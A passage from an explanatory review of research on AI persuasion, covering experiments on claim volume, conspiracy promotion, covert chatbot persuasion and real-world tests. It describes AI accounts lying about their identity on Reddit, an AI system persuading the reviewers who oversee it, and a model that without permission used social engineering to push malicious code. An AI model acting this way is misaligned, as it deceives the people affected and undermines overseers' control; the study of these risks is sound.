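| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

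The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

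The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might persuade because each adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include an argument that moves a given person, or because people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, the AI resembles a cuckoo chick that gets more food by calling faster than a whole brood.

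Most of the effect had worn off by a follow-up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations.

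### When persuasion is an exploit

An agent can change someone's mind without exploiting them. If V is how convinced a person is and W is how well the evidence supports the claim, a good argument for a true conclusion scores high on both. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to get people to act is to find an action that really benefits them and show them the evidence. A very capable AI system could be extremely persuasive in this way without fooling anyone.

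Experiments on conspiracy theories show that AI persuasion depends heavily on reasons, or at least on what look like reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, about as much as when it was trying to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The effect was clearly smaller only when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This supports the sceptics, since the effect came from meaningful content rather than peculiar wording.

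The same method can promote falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It substantially changed average belief in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the theory. People's judgement therefore did not consistently favour the truth.

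Changes to the AI did more to protect people. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Correcting people after the conversation reversed the effect. But the first two protections depend on whoever controls the AI, and the third depends on someone noticing that the person has been misled. An agent trying to deceive people would try to avoid all three.

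### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, which an agent can't usually count on. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

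Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. This is probably partly because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. The result is better evidence that covert persuaders get few chances than that their arguments fail when they get one. Having few chances is still a real limit for most purposes, just as a flower can deceive only the insects that come near it.

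Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to AI models, and finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having an effect in the real world. Linch reaches a similar view and rates current systems as more persuasive than the typical person but less persuasive than the typical professional persuader. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, so the lack of visible effects is only moderate evidence that AI persuasion isn't working.

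Linch also describes a test in a real setting, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, partly by lying about who they were. One posed as a trauma counsellor. Laboratory experiments rarely allow such deception, so they may underestimate what a dishonest agent could do. On the other hand, the forum's users had come looking for arguments.

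Lack of access protects an overseer less than a voter, because someone who reviews an AI system's plans has to read what the system writes, perhaps every day. The agent can then converse openly with the reviewer, which covert persuaders can't do with their targets, and it gets feedback on which proposals the reviewer approves. The reviewer can limit the length of each proposal, since the AI's lead over debaters disappeared at human length and speed, and can check the AI's claims independently.

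At least one AI system has already tried to influence a person in order to complete a task. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which a model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity problem. Without permission, the model used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.
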